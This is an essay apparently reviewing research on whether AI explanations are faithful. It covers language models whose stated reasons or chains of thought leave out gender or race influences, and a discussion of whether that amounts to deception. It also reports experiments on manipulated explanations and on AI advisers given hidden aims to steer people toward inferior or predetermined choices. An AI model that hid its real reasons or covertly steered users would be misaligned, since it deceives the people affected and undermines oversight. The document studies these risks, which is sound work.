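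In their test, another language model sees a decision and has to predict the decision in a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Random variation in the models' answers limits the highest possible score. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%, even a reader who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored 78%.

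Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. A model therefore seems to have a small advantage in explaining its own decisions, but most of the predictive value comes from reasons that any capable model could have guessed.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men unless it swerves and kills four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve and cited a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same, so an explanation from a model of that generation could still hide the influence of gender behind a neutral principle.

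In predictions of income from the Adult census data, however, changes in education and occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, while changes in sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models had difficulty describing how they used complicated, relevant information, and that their explanations were not mainly hiding social bias.

This result is compatible with the hidden influences in hiring and admissions. An explanation that correctly emphasises grades predicts most of a model's decisions. If gender changes only three or four decisions in 100, omitting it hardly lowers the explanation's score, even though the effect matters a great deal to those applicants. The income task also gives a model less reason to avoid mentioning gender, because it asks the model to predict American earnings in 1994 rather than judge who deserves a job.

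### Deception, ignorance or summary

A model that leaves gender out of its explanation would be deceptive if it had information about gender's effect and produced the explanation to keep the reader from learning of it. Young leans toward this reading of the hint experiments and suggests that models recognise a hint's influence in their reasoning and systematically suppress it in their answers. But the differences between hints fit poorly with a simple attempt to hide wrongdoing. The chains of thought acknowledged answers obtained through "unauthorized access" 79.4% of the time, but a harmless appeal to consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. The unauthorized-access hint explicitly told the model to use the information, which may have made it harder to leave out.

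Training could teach models to consistently omit sensitive influences from their explanations, even without any intent to hide them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* notes that people who rate a model's responses during training may penalise it for admitting that it relied on a stereotype. The model would then learn to avoid the admission, which is easier than learning to avoid the stereotype. As a result, race and gender would be the influences that models were least likely to mention.

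A model may also be unable to identify what influenced it. When Gemini assessed Christopher Taylor, it had no second file to compare him with. His name may have made his exam score seem slightly more important, in which case citing the score would be a sincere but incomplete explanation. Karvonen and Marks's intervention indicates that models represent race internally and that this representation affects decisions, but a model can use information without being able to report that it did. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured suggests that models have limited ability to identify what causes their decisions.

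A model's failure to disclose an influence is harder to attribute to ignorance when the influence is written in its reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The models followed such thoughts without disclosing them. Even so, a model could have access to the inserted text without recognizing that it had changed the answer.

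A more modest reading is that the written reasoning was never meant to be a complete account. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the evaluation group METR, treats a chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that require planning or memory. A model needs to write down the steps of a long calculation, but it can react to a name without writing anything. Karvonen and Marks likewise suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on difficult problems than in résumé screening, where a plausible justification is easy to produce. This reading explains well why the models didn't mention race, but it fits less well with Anthropic's finding that reasoning that left out hints was often longer than reasoning that mentioned them.

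The hiring and admissions studies show that the models' explanations omit sensitive influences, but not that the models are deceptive. The omissions could result from summarising and from the models' limited access to what influenced their decisions, perhaps with some learned avoidance of sensitive subjects. A false denial in reply to a direct question would be stronger evidence of deception, though a model without that access could give one too. Whether or not its model is deceptive, the university is responsible for the omissions if it knows that these explanations can leave out ethnicity and still sends them to applicants as the reasons for its decisions.

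## Experiments with people: judging fairness from an explanation

Leaving ethnicity out of an explanation hides its influence only if readers do not suspect that influence anyway. To test this, researchers have shown people explanations of biased systems and asked them to rate the systems' fairness, correct their recommendations or say whether they would appeal. In most of these experiments, participants played someone who uses a model, such as a judge, lender or hiring manager, and had little at stake themselves.

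### Trust in a model that uses race

The theorems about accurate but misleading explanations assume that people judge a model by the features in its explanation. To test this, Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They asked the students which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use, and which it should ignore, when predicting whether someone would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender, and to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

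Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but ignoring jail history and missed court dates. One of its rules classed a black man as risky if he did not pay rent. They produced three explanations of the model, which differed in the features they could mention. Each of 41 students saw, at random, either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

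| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with everything | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with welcome features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups were small. Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give their sizes, but the percentages fit 1 of 11 students trusting the model, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8, which would account for 39 of the 41 students. If so, 2 of the 21 students who saw race and gender trusted the model, compared with 14 of the 18 who did not see them. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, and the students' stated reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The difference between 70% and 88% could be due to one or two students, so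 it is weak evidence that adding welcome features increases trust further.

Lakkaraju and Bastani warned every student that the explanations were only correlational: the rules could match the model's decisions without showing what caused them. Most of the students who saw no mention of race trusted the model anyway. The warning might still have made some of them more cautious, but the study could not test this because every student received it. The earlier survey might have had a similar effect, because it asked the same students which features a model should not use. Readers without that preparation might pay less attention to whether race appears in an explanation.

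The other six students explored the model with interactive software. They could, for instance, ask how it treated defendants of different races and get rules organised by race. Only one of the six trusted the model. With so few people, the true rate of trust could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 64%, but the result makes sense because these students could ask about race, which two of the explanations left out. A provider that wanted to hide the influence of race would presumably not offer such software.

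Also, people who say they would deploy a model may not rely on it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A judge who trusted the model after reading the explanation that listed only welcome features might still rarely change a bail decision because of the model.

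### Whether omission creates trust

The students' answers could mean that people take the absence of race as a sign that a model is fair, or that people trust models by default and lose that trust when they see race mentioned. The bail study cannot distinguish between these interpretations because every student saw either the model or an explanation of it.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested a similar contrast on a larger scale. They asked 600 people to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer, and for two-thirds of the participants, software based on LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation. One group saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband",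 while another saw them from a model that used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten".

Both models gave the same 14 recommendations, including the same mistakes, all of which followed gender stereotypes. Even so, participants rated the first model's fairness at 2.54 out of 5 on average and the second's at 3.53. The difference may be justified, because the questions were about the AI's procedures. One was directly about whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words, and participants could reasonably think that classifying people by their pronouns is a worse procedure. But it would be wrong to conclude that the second model's recommendations were less skewed.

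Schoeffer and colleagues did not ask the group that saw no highlights for fairness ratings, so their experiment cannot separate the two interpretations either. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared fairness ratings with and without explanations. Its 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. The researchers took real loan records and added an invented gender or college to each one. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, and others saw the college, which was a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. About 60% of participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction.

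When the chart included gender, participants rated the model's fairness between genders 0.89 points lower than people who saw no chart did. When it included the college instead, the rating was 0.11 points higher than with no chart, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

This result favours the second interpretation, at least for people who use a model. If a university's letter left out ethnicity, most readers would keep their existing assumptions about the admissions model, so the letter would not have to convince anyone that the model is fair.

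Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which participants became more accepting of a sensitive feature after learning that it made a model more accurate or evened out its errors between groups. A reader who objects to any mention of gender may therefore reject a model that uses gender to correct an existing disadvantage, and accept one that disadvantages women through a proxy for gender.

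### Telling people about a proxy

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the proxy with some help. In the first round, each participant judged ten applicants, and the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The researchers then told everyone about this gap and explained that, under a common American standard, the women's rate should be at least 80% of the men's. Some of the participants who saw colleges also received a chart showing how strongly each college was associated with women. The rest read only a general warning about proxies, with postcode and race as the example. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

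For the participants who saw colleges, the answers changed as follows between the two rounds:

| What the researchers disclosed | Chart of feature contributions | Perceived fairness | Women predicted to repay on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap | No | −0.21 (not significant) | +3 points (not significant) |
| The gap and the colleges' link to gender | No | −0.42 | +8 points (not significant) |
| The gap | Yes | −0.43 | +7 points |
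| The gap and the colleges' link to gender | Yes | −0.66 | +10 points |

People needed to know both that the model was biased and how the bias worked. Without the chart, they could only guess that women's colleges counted against applicants. When they had the chart without the disclosure, they could see that a particular college lowered the prediction, but they often did not connect it with gender.

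Participants' comments on their decisions illustrate this. Before the disclosures, some of those without the chart relied on their own opinions of the colleges, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". Some of those with the chart followed the model and wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college. One participant who had read only the general warning suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to recognise discrimination from the charts. Even after seeing the full list, some people had trouble remembering which colleges were which. Women's colleges are a fairly obvious proxy, but few applicants would know if three ordinary-looking schools accounted for nearly all of a university's minority applicants.

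The second-round improvements are less impressive than they look. The charts had made participants' predictions for women worse in the first round, and the disclosures mostly undid this. People who had both the chart and the full disclosure treated women and men no more equally than people who had neither. The experiment also had no group that judged the second ten applicants without any disclosure, so practice and the fairness questions that everyone answered between the rounds may have contributed to the change.

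### Correcting biased recommendations

People who recognise a bias may still follow it. In the first round of the loan experiment, participants who saw from the chart that the model used gender rated it as less fair, but they also followed its bias more closely. The share of women they predicted would repay on time was 13 percentage points lower than among participants without the chart. When the model used colleges instead of gender, the difference was seven points. Predictions for men hardly changed in either case.

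Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise unfair predictions. One participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". In a sense this was correct, because the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid late more often. Following the bias therefore made predictions more accurate by the study's own measure. Lenders face the same temptation to follow a bias when past discrimination has shaped their records.

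In the experiment with biographies, by contrast, participants who saw gendered words highlighted resisted the stereotypes. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article, that they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than those who saw job-related words highlighted. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the male ones. Gendered highlights halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 points, while job-related highlights widened it.

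The smaller gap did not come from better judgment. Participants with gendered highlights mistook fewer female professors for teachers but more male professors, though both changes were only marginally significant. Overall accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 58.0% with gendered ones and 56.9% with job-related ones, with no significant differences. The AI alone was right about eight of the 14 people, or 57%. The highlights affected how often participants overrode the AI but did not help them find its mistakes.

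The participants who considered the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who considered it fairest overrode 31%. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this, since an explanation that hides a sensitive influence may lead people to think better of a model and to follow it more often.

The two experiments produced conflicting results on whether showing gender makes decisions fairer. This may be because Goyal and colleagues compared how many women and men received a favourable prediction, while Schoeffer and colleagues compared errors. The tasks also differed. Someone who reads a biography can judge independently whether its subject is a professor, but a few facts about a borrower give little basis for disagreeing with a chart in which being female counts against her.

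In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), the explanations never mentioned gender and people worked with the AI for longer. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times: 20 alone, 20 with advice from an AI assistant and 20 alone again. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills. When a man competed with a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half, regardless of the scores.

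Half of the participants also received counterfactual explanations, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." These explanations were false, because no score could have changed the recommendation. But they always cited a score on which the rejected candidate was weaker, so they looked plausible.

Participants followed about 70% of the assistant's recommendations whether or not they received explanations. Their trust in it did not differ significantly either, which is further evidence that an explanation that omits gender can conceal bias without increasing trust. Each participant saw the assistant choose the same gender in all 14 mixed-gender pairs, yet only eight of the 294 mentioned systematic bias when Kuhl and Bush asked whether they had noticed anything about the assistant. Another 51 tried to work out how it decided and suggested other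 patterns, such as a preference for education or for the candidate on the left. More people may have noticed the bias than reported it, because the question was optional and about a third gave no substantive answer. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, so she has much less evidence to judge from than the participants did.

When they chose alone again, participants who had received advice without explanations leaned more toward the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had received explanations leaned the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations made people dimly aware of the bias, and that they then overcompensated, but this is hard to confirm because so few people reported any bias. The result also comes from only 130 participants in four groups, because Kuhl and Bush could use only people who had seen equally qualified candidates both before and after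 the advice. It conflicts with an earlier experiment on rental housing, described by Goyal and colleagues, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after the AI's help ended. Explanations that omit gender may therefore affect later decisions, but the direction is uncertain.

### Deciding whether to appeal

A rejected applicant's main decision is whether to challenge the result. An experiment from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin suggests that almost any explanation makes a challenge less likely. According to a November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

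On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the general description and 4.33 with the account of the recommendation. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22 when people received an explanation. The general description gave no reasons for the ruling, but it reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as the specific account did. If real applicants react in the same way, a university could discourage appeals with a leaflet about its software, without having to choose which reasons to reveal.

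The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to a feeling of being respected. They present the result as good news for courts, which it would be if the rulings were sound, because needless appeals waste everyone's time and money. But the reported scores do not show whether participants could still recognise a ruling that deserved an appeal. If an explanation discouraged appeals against fair and unfair rulings equally, more of a court's mistakes would go uncorrected.

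The effect may also be larger or smaller for people with a real case. In an experiment by Pfeuffer, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, 929 participants judged how fairly an AI had allocated resources. The experiment varied how transparent the AI was, but the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness was whether the outcome was favourable. Someone who has lost a university place might therefore be more suspicious than a law student evaluating a bail model, or a paid volunteer earning five pence for each correct guess about a stranger's job. She might also be too discouraged to appeal, whatever the letter said. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on the British justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes had affected the people whose cases went through them.

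## Experiments with people: explanations that change beliefs and choices

A provider can use explanations to steer people as well as to hide reasons from them. For example, a university that wants case workers to follow its model's recommendations, or rejected applicants to give up, could write or select explanations to encourage this. Researchers have tested how well such explanations work, mostly on paid online participants whose decisions had no consequences outside the experiment.

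### Arguing for a wrong answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to judge 20 news headlines each on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each judgment, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their own. Some also saw an explanation for the AI's verdict. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback. The researchers generated the explanations by having the language model GPT-3 complete "This is true because" and "This is false because" for every headline. Other participants judged trivia, which brought the total to about 24,000 judgments.

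A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The explanation's added effect was a little under half that of the verdict alone.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This may be due to participants' initial ratings rather than better arguments. A participant who had already judged a headline correctly had much more room to change her rating when a deceptive explanation contradicted her than when an honest one agreed with her. The researchers had not included this comparison in the plan they registered before the experiment.

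Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations led to ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, enough to cancel the increase a deceptive explanation typically caused. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The researchers suggest teaching people to recognise faulty logic, but this would not help the applicant in the admissions example. The explanation "Your total was 44.5 and the pass mark is 50, so we rejected you" is true and logically valid, but it hides the deduction for ethnicity inside the total.

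Participants who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly less susceptible to deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it more after a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, varied how a language model argued for its answers to exam questions. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with the AI's answer and an explanation. The answer was wrong for 30 questions and correct for ten. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

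| Ratings | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, which covers about 65% of the ratings and shows almost equal trust in wrong and correct answers. This comparison exaggerates how easily people were fooled, because the ratings are sorted into rows by a reason that participants gave after seeing the answer. Someone who recognised a mistake would probably say she had relied on her own knowledge, which would put her rating in the second row. Across all ratings, participants trusted wrong answers about 0.4 points less than correct ones.

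On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones, by 0.20 points. This result is more relevant to people affected by AI decisions, because a rejected applicant, for example, also has no easy way to check what the university tells her.

Participants were most receptive to explanations that resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and expressions of empathy generally worked less well. Fan and colleagues rank particular combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and format, but each of the 126 combinations received an average of about 49 ratings of wrong answers, so the order is partly due to chance. The study measured trust, so it does not show how many participants would have acted on a wrong answer.

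Evidence that explanations mislead people can also weaken on closer analysis. Cohen and colleagues claimed to have found a "persuasion paradox" in the first version of a 2026 study but dropped the claim in the revised version. There, differences in how well participants recovered from errors were just short of statistical significance (p = .055), which neither establishes an effect nor rules one out.

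### Predicting how the reader will react

A provider can use records of how people responded to earlier explanations to design new ones. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried this with feature attributions. They first collected decisions from 272 people who were given an AI's recommendation and an explanation. Each participant worked on one of four tasks, such as predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend.

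The researchers then trained a small neural network, H, to predict a participant's decision from the case x, the AI's recommendation y and the explanation e. Its predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. Finally, a program searched for a new explanation e′ that would make a chosen decision as likely as possible:

minimise loss(H(x, y, e′), chosen decision), subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = sign(y)

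The loss is small when H predicts the decision that the provider wants. The condition on the right keeps the explanation consistent with the recommendation. For instance, if the AI predicts a high income, the features' contributions must still add up to a positive number. The search did not require access to the AI, so the numbers it produced did not describe how the AI had reached its recommendation.

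Li and Yin tried to steer participants toward discriminatory judgments. In two tasks, the aim was to make them predict high incomes for men and low ones for women, and expect black defendants but not white ones to reoffend. In the other two, participants judged whether texts were biased or toxic. The intended answer depended on the text's political leaning in the bias task and on whether it was directed at black or white people in the toxicity task. About 300 new participants saw the altered explanations, and others saw genuine LIME or SHAP explanations of the same recommendations.

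The altered explanations made decisions significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, and the difference in the toxicity task was marginally significant. The researchers measured fairness by comparing two groups' error rates, for example how often participants wrongly expected black and white defendants to reoffend. They compared both false alarms and missed cases but report a significant difference in only one of these per task. Although the effect was not uniform, the results are good evidence that a provider can steer groups of people toward discrimination without changing the AI's recommendations.

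Li and Yin also used the method to steer people toward decisions more likely to be correct. This improved accuracy in three of the tasks, but not in the toxicity task, where participants with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. A company could therefore collect data on case workers' reactions to help them make fewer mistakes, and later use the same data to make them reject more applicants.

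Explanations can also be tailored to one person's priorities. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) inferred the criteria each of 167 participants used to make decisions, then varied how closely the AI's explanations matched those criteria. For instance, someone who judged applicants mainly by their essays might read that the AI had done the same.

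In an objective task and a subjective one, closer matches made participants agree with the AI's advice more often and made them more alike in how susceptible they were. In a high-stakes task, however, closer matches mainly raised participants' subjective ratings without improving their decisions, a difference that measuring satisfaction alone would not have shown.

Yang and colleagues also asked about the ethics of inaccurate explanations that fit the reader's criteria. Participants found them much less acceptable in the high-stakes task than in the subjective one, but generally expected providers to disclose such manipulation. A university that secretly adapted its explanations to each case worker would probably violate this expectation.

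### Choosing what to show or emphasise

A provider doesn't need to invent explanations if it has many to choose from. Fukuchi and Yamada tested their nudging software, "Nudge-XAI", in stock-trading simulations, with mixed results.

In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) had participants trade one company's shares for 60 simulated days. An AI estimated how likely the price was to rise, fall or stay about the same. For each outcome, a language model wrote two supporting sentences, and another program highlighted relevant parts of the price chart. This gave nine explanations a day and 512 possible selections from them. The software could always show arguments for both buying and selling, much as the provider in Zhou and Joachims's experiment could often justify either decision about a defendant.

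A separate program calculated how many shares each participant should hold, but participants never saw this number. The software showed them the selection of explanations that it predicted would bring their order closest to this target.

When the AI's predictions were right 75% of the time, the 39 participants who received selected explanations followed the hidden target more closely, and generally earned more, than people who had seen all nine explanations or only those for the most likely outcome. When the AI was right only a third of the time, selected explanations did not bring another 35 participants closer to the target, and these participants earned less than people who had seen all nine. The groups were small, and the comparison groups had taken part in an earlier experiment, so these results are only suggestive.

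Fukuchi and Yamada think participants may have recognised the unreliable AI and chosen not to follow it. Participants could compare its predictions with later prices in the simulation.

In another experiment, *Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* (2024), a small robot presented the explanations. It emphasised some of them by raising its voice, swinging its left arm and lighting up its eyes. Participants started with one million virtual yen and traded for 45 days. Their average final assets depended on how the software chose what to emphasise:

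| Method of choosing what to emphasise | Participants | Average final assets (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, weighted by the AI's predictions | 88 | 1,015,200 |
| To steer toward a trading program's suggestions | 51 | 1,011,400 |
| To steer toward the right trade, using the next day's price | 53 | 1,026,300 |

Even steering that used advance knowledge of prices increased final assets by only about 1% over random emphasis. Individual results varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. The more realistic version, which relied on a trading program, did slightly worse than random emphasis.

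Participants reacted in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Fukuchi and Yamada later divided the 51 participants in the realistic version into four groups by their trading patterns. Sixteen followed the hidden suggestions closely, and 14 followed them too late to avoid losses. Another 10 traded cautiously and still did fairly well. The remaining 11 tended to do the opposite of what the software suggested in the first half of the experiment, and they had the worst results.

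*Dynamic Explanation Emphasis in Human-XAI Interaction with Communication Robot* suggests a reason for this resistance. The robot repeatedly emphasised the same point when a participant's holdings were far from the target, which may have made its intention obvious. If its guidance then turned out to be wrong, participants may have started to distrust it. A university that sends each applicant a single letter would not face this risk.

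### Advisers with a hidden aim

In a conversation, an AI can steer people by recommending options and answering objections, as well as by explaining its reasons. In two studies from 2026, participants talked with an AI that had been given an aim they did not know about.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues published the first experiment, *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, in the journal PNAS. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four solutions, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser for at least ten turns.

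One adviser was neutral. Another had secret instructions to promote a particular inferior option, and scored 100 points if the user chose it, 50 for any other inferior option and nothing for the best one. A third had the same aim and a set of established influence tactics. The two advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that participants would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The largest shift in preferences was 38 percentage points for financial problems and 20 for emotional problems. Adding influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

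The score depended only on the outcome, so an adviser could have used false statements, selective true ones or both. The experiment therefore cannot show whether falsehoods were necessary. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people might choose more carefully if they had to pay for a fitness tracker or repair a real friendship.

The AI in the second study had to be honest. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task and an AI agent to help them. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts spent about an hour estimating the benefits of an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and then recommending whether to expand or end it. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, and two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic.

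The analysts faced four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree, such as how to measure productivity. For each one, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had determined which option the agent favoured, so they would have chosen it about half the time if the agent had had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other one (86% compared with 14%). Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised the probability of switching by 53 percentage points.

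The agent also favoured a randomly chosen final recommendation, but this preference had a much smaller effect (17 points), which was not statistically significant (p = .069). The earlier decisions seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. An agent could thus influence a conclusion through apparently technical choices, even if the analyst would have resisted direct advice about what to recommend.

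Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. This weakens the usual protection against adjusting a plan to fit early results, but an effect of 72 points is too large to be explained by a convenient choice of statistical test.

The effect was larger than in the PNAS experiment, but this does not mean that honest steering works better than dishonest steering, because the choices were different. The analysts were choosing between two reasonable options, so following the agent was not a mistake and did them no harm, whereas Sabour and colleagues had to move people away from an option designed to be the best. The study of analysts establishes that steering requires no falsehood, at least when the evidence leaves room for judgment, as it does in many admissions decisions. A supplier could make its software favour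 applicants who pay full fees, and case workers might follow the software because it gave them a good argument each time.

### Signs that people noticed

Few of these experiments directly tested whether participants had noticed that they were being steered. Danry and colleagues told their participants about the deception afterwards, and the trading experiments did not measure awareness.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and satisfying as genuine ones, and Li and Yin conclude from this that people generally failed to detect anything wrong. But a person can find an explanation useful and still doubt it, so similar ratings do not prove that nobody noticed. In the toxicity task, participants also trusted the AI significantly less with altered explanations than with LIME explanations. The manipulation may have been easier to recognise in that task because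 people could read the text and see whether the highlighted words were offensive.

Suspicion can also build up over time. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, average trust fell from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, a small drop given that the advice was wrong on three out of four questions.

Some participants in the PNAS experiment mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. Still, between 76% and 87% of participants called the advisers with a hidden aim helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of problem. For the neutral adviser, the figure was 97.5% in the financial scenarios but 87.2% in the emotional ones, almost the same as for the better-rated of the other two. So a university could not rely on satisfaction surveys to find out whether its software was steering people.

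The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Some may have found the arguments convincing and seen no reason to say where they came from. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work. A case worker could sincerely believe this about herself and give a rejected applicant the software's arguments as her own reasons. The applicant would then have no indication that the software, or the company that supplied it, had influenced the decision.

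## Deployed systems and court cases: what people have been told

An outsider can't judge a real explanation without knowing what produced the decision. Organisations rarely reveal this, so the best evidence comes from people who learned it another way. Researchers bought advertisements on Facebook to see how the company would explain them, and lawsuits in Austria and the United States revealed details that the people affected had never seen.

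### Facebook's advertising explanations

Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this?" button in 2014. In a typical explanation, Facebook told a user that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music, and that there might be other reasons she saw the ad, such as her age or where she lived.

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, compared such explanations with the targeting criteria actually used, which they knew because they placed the advertisements themselves. A browser extension recorded the explanations shown to 35 volunteers, mostly colleagues and relatives. To reach these few people, the researchers usually bid about three times the suggested price. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, producing 254 explanations for 14 people.

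To test whether the explanations were complete, the researchers ran 79 campaigns with two or three criteria each, such as an interest in video games and an interest in photography. Every recipient met all the criteria, but no explanation named more than one of them. Other tests, some of which used the same campaigns, looked at what the explanations left out or added:

| What the advertiser chose | What the explanation mentioned | Campaigns |
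|---|---|---|
| Two criteria of the same kind | Only the more common one | 23 |
| A group to exclude | Nothing about the exclusion | 3 |
| A criterion from Acxiom, a company that sells personal data | "Data provided by Acxiom", but not the criterion | 3 |
| No location | The user's own location, as a possible reason | 65 |

When the criteria were of different kinds, demographic criteria took precedence over interests, interests over the advertiser's own customer lists, and customer lists over behaviour, such as the type of phone a person used. The researchers tested most of these combinations at most four times, so the order is less certain than the finding that the explanations were incomplete.

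Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could exploit the preference for common criteria by adding one that almost everyone meets. Asia Times gives the example of an advertiser who targets people with incomes below $20,000 and adds the criterion "interested in Facebook". In the study's ranking, however, an interest would not displace a demographic criterion, so the advertiser would need to add a common criterion of the same kind or a higher-ranked one. Income was in any case among the criteria that data companies supplied, which the explanations in the tests did not name. These companies provided about 45% of the criteria available to American advertisers. Facebook responded, according to Quartz, that it aimed to catch malicious advertisers when it reviewed their advertisements before publication.

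The researchers did not believe that Facebook was misleading people intentionally. They suspected that its software filled in the user's current location whenever the advertiser had not specified one. But Facebook deliberately left the purchased data off a separate page that listed what it had inferred about each user. A Facebook representative said this was because the company had not collected those data itself.

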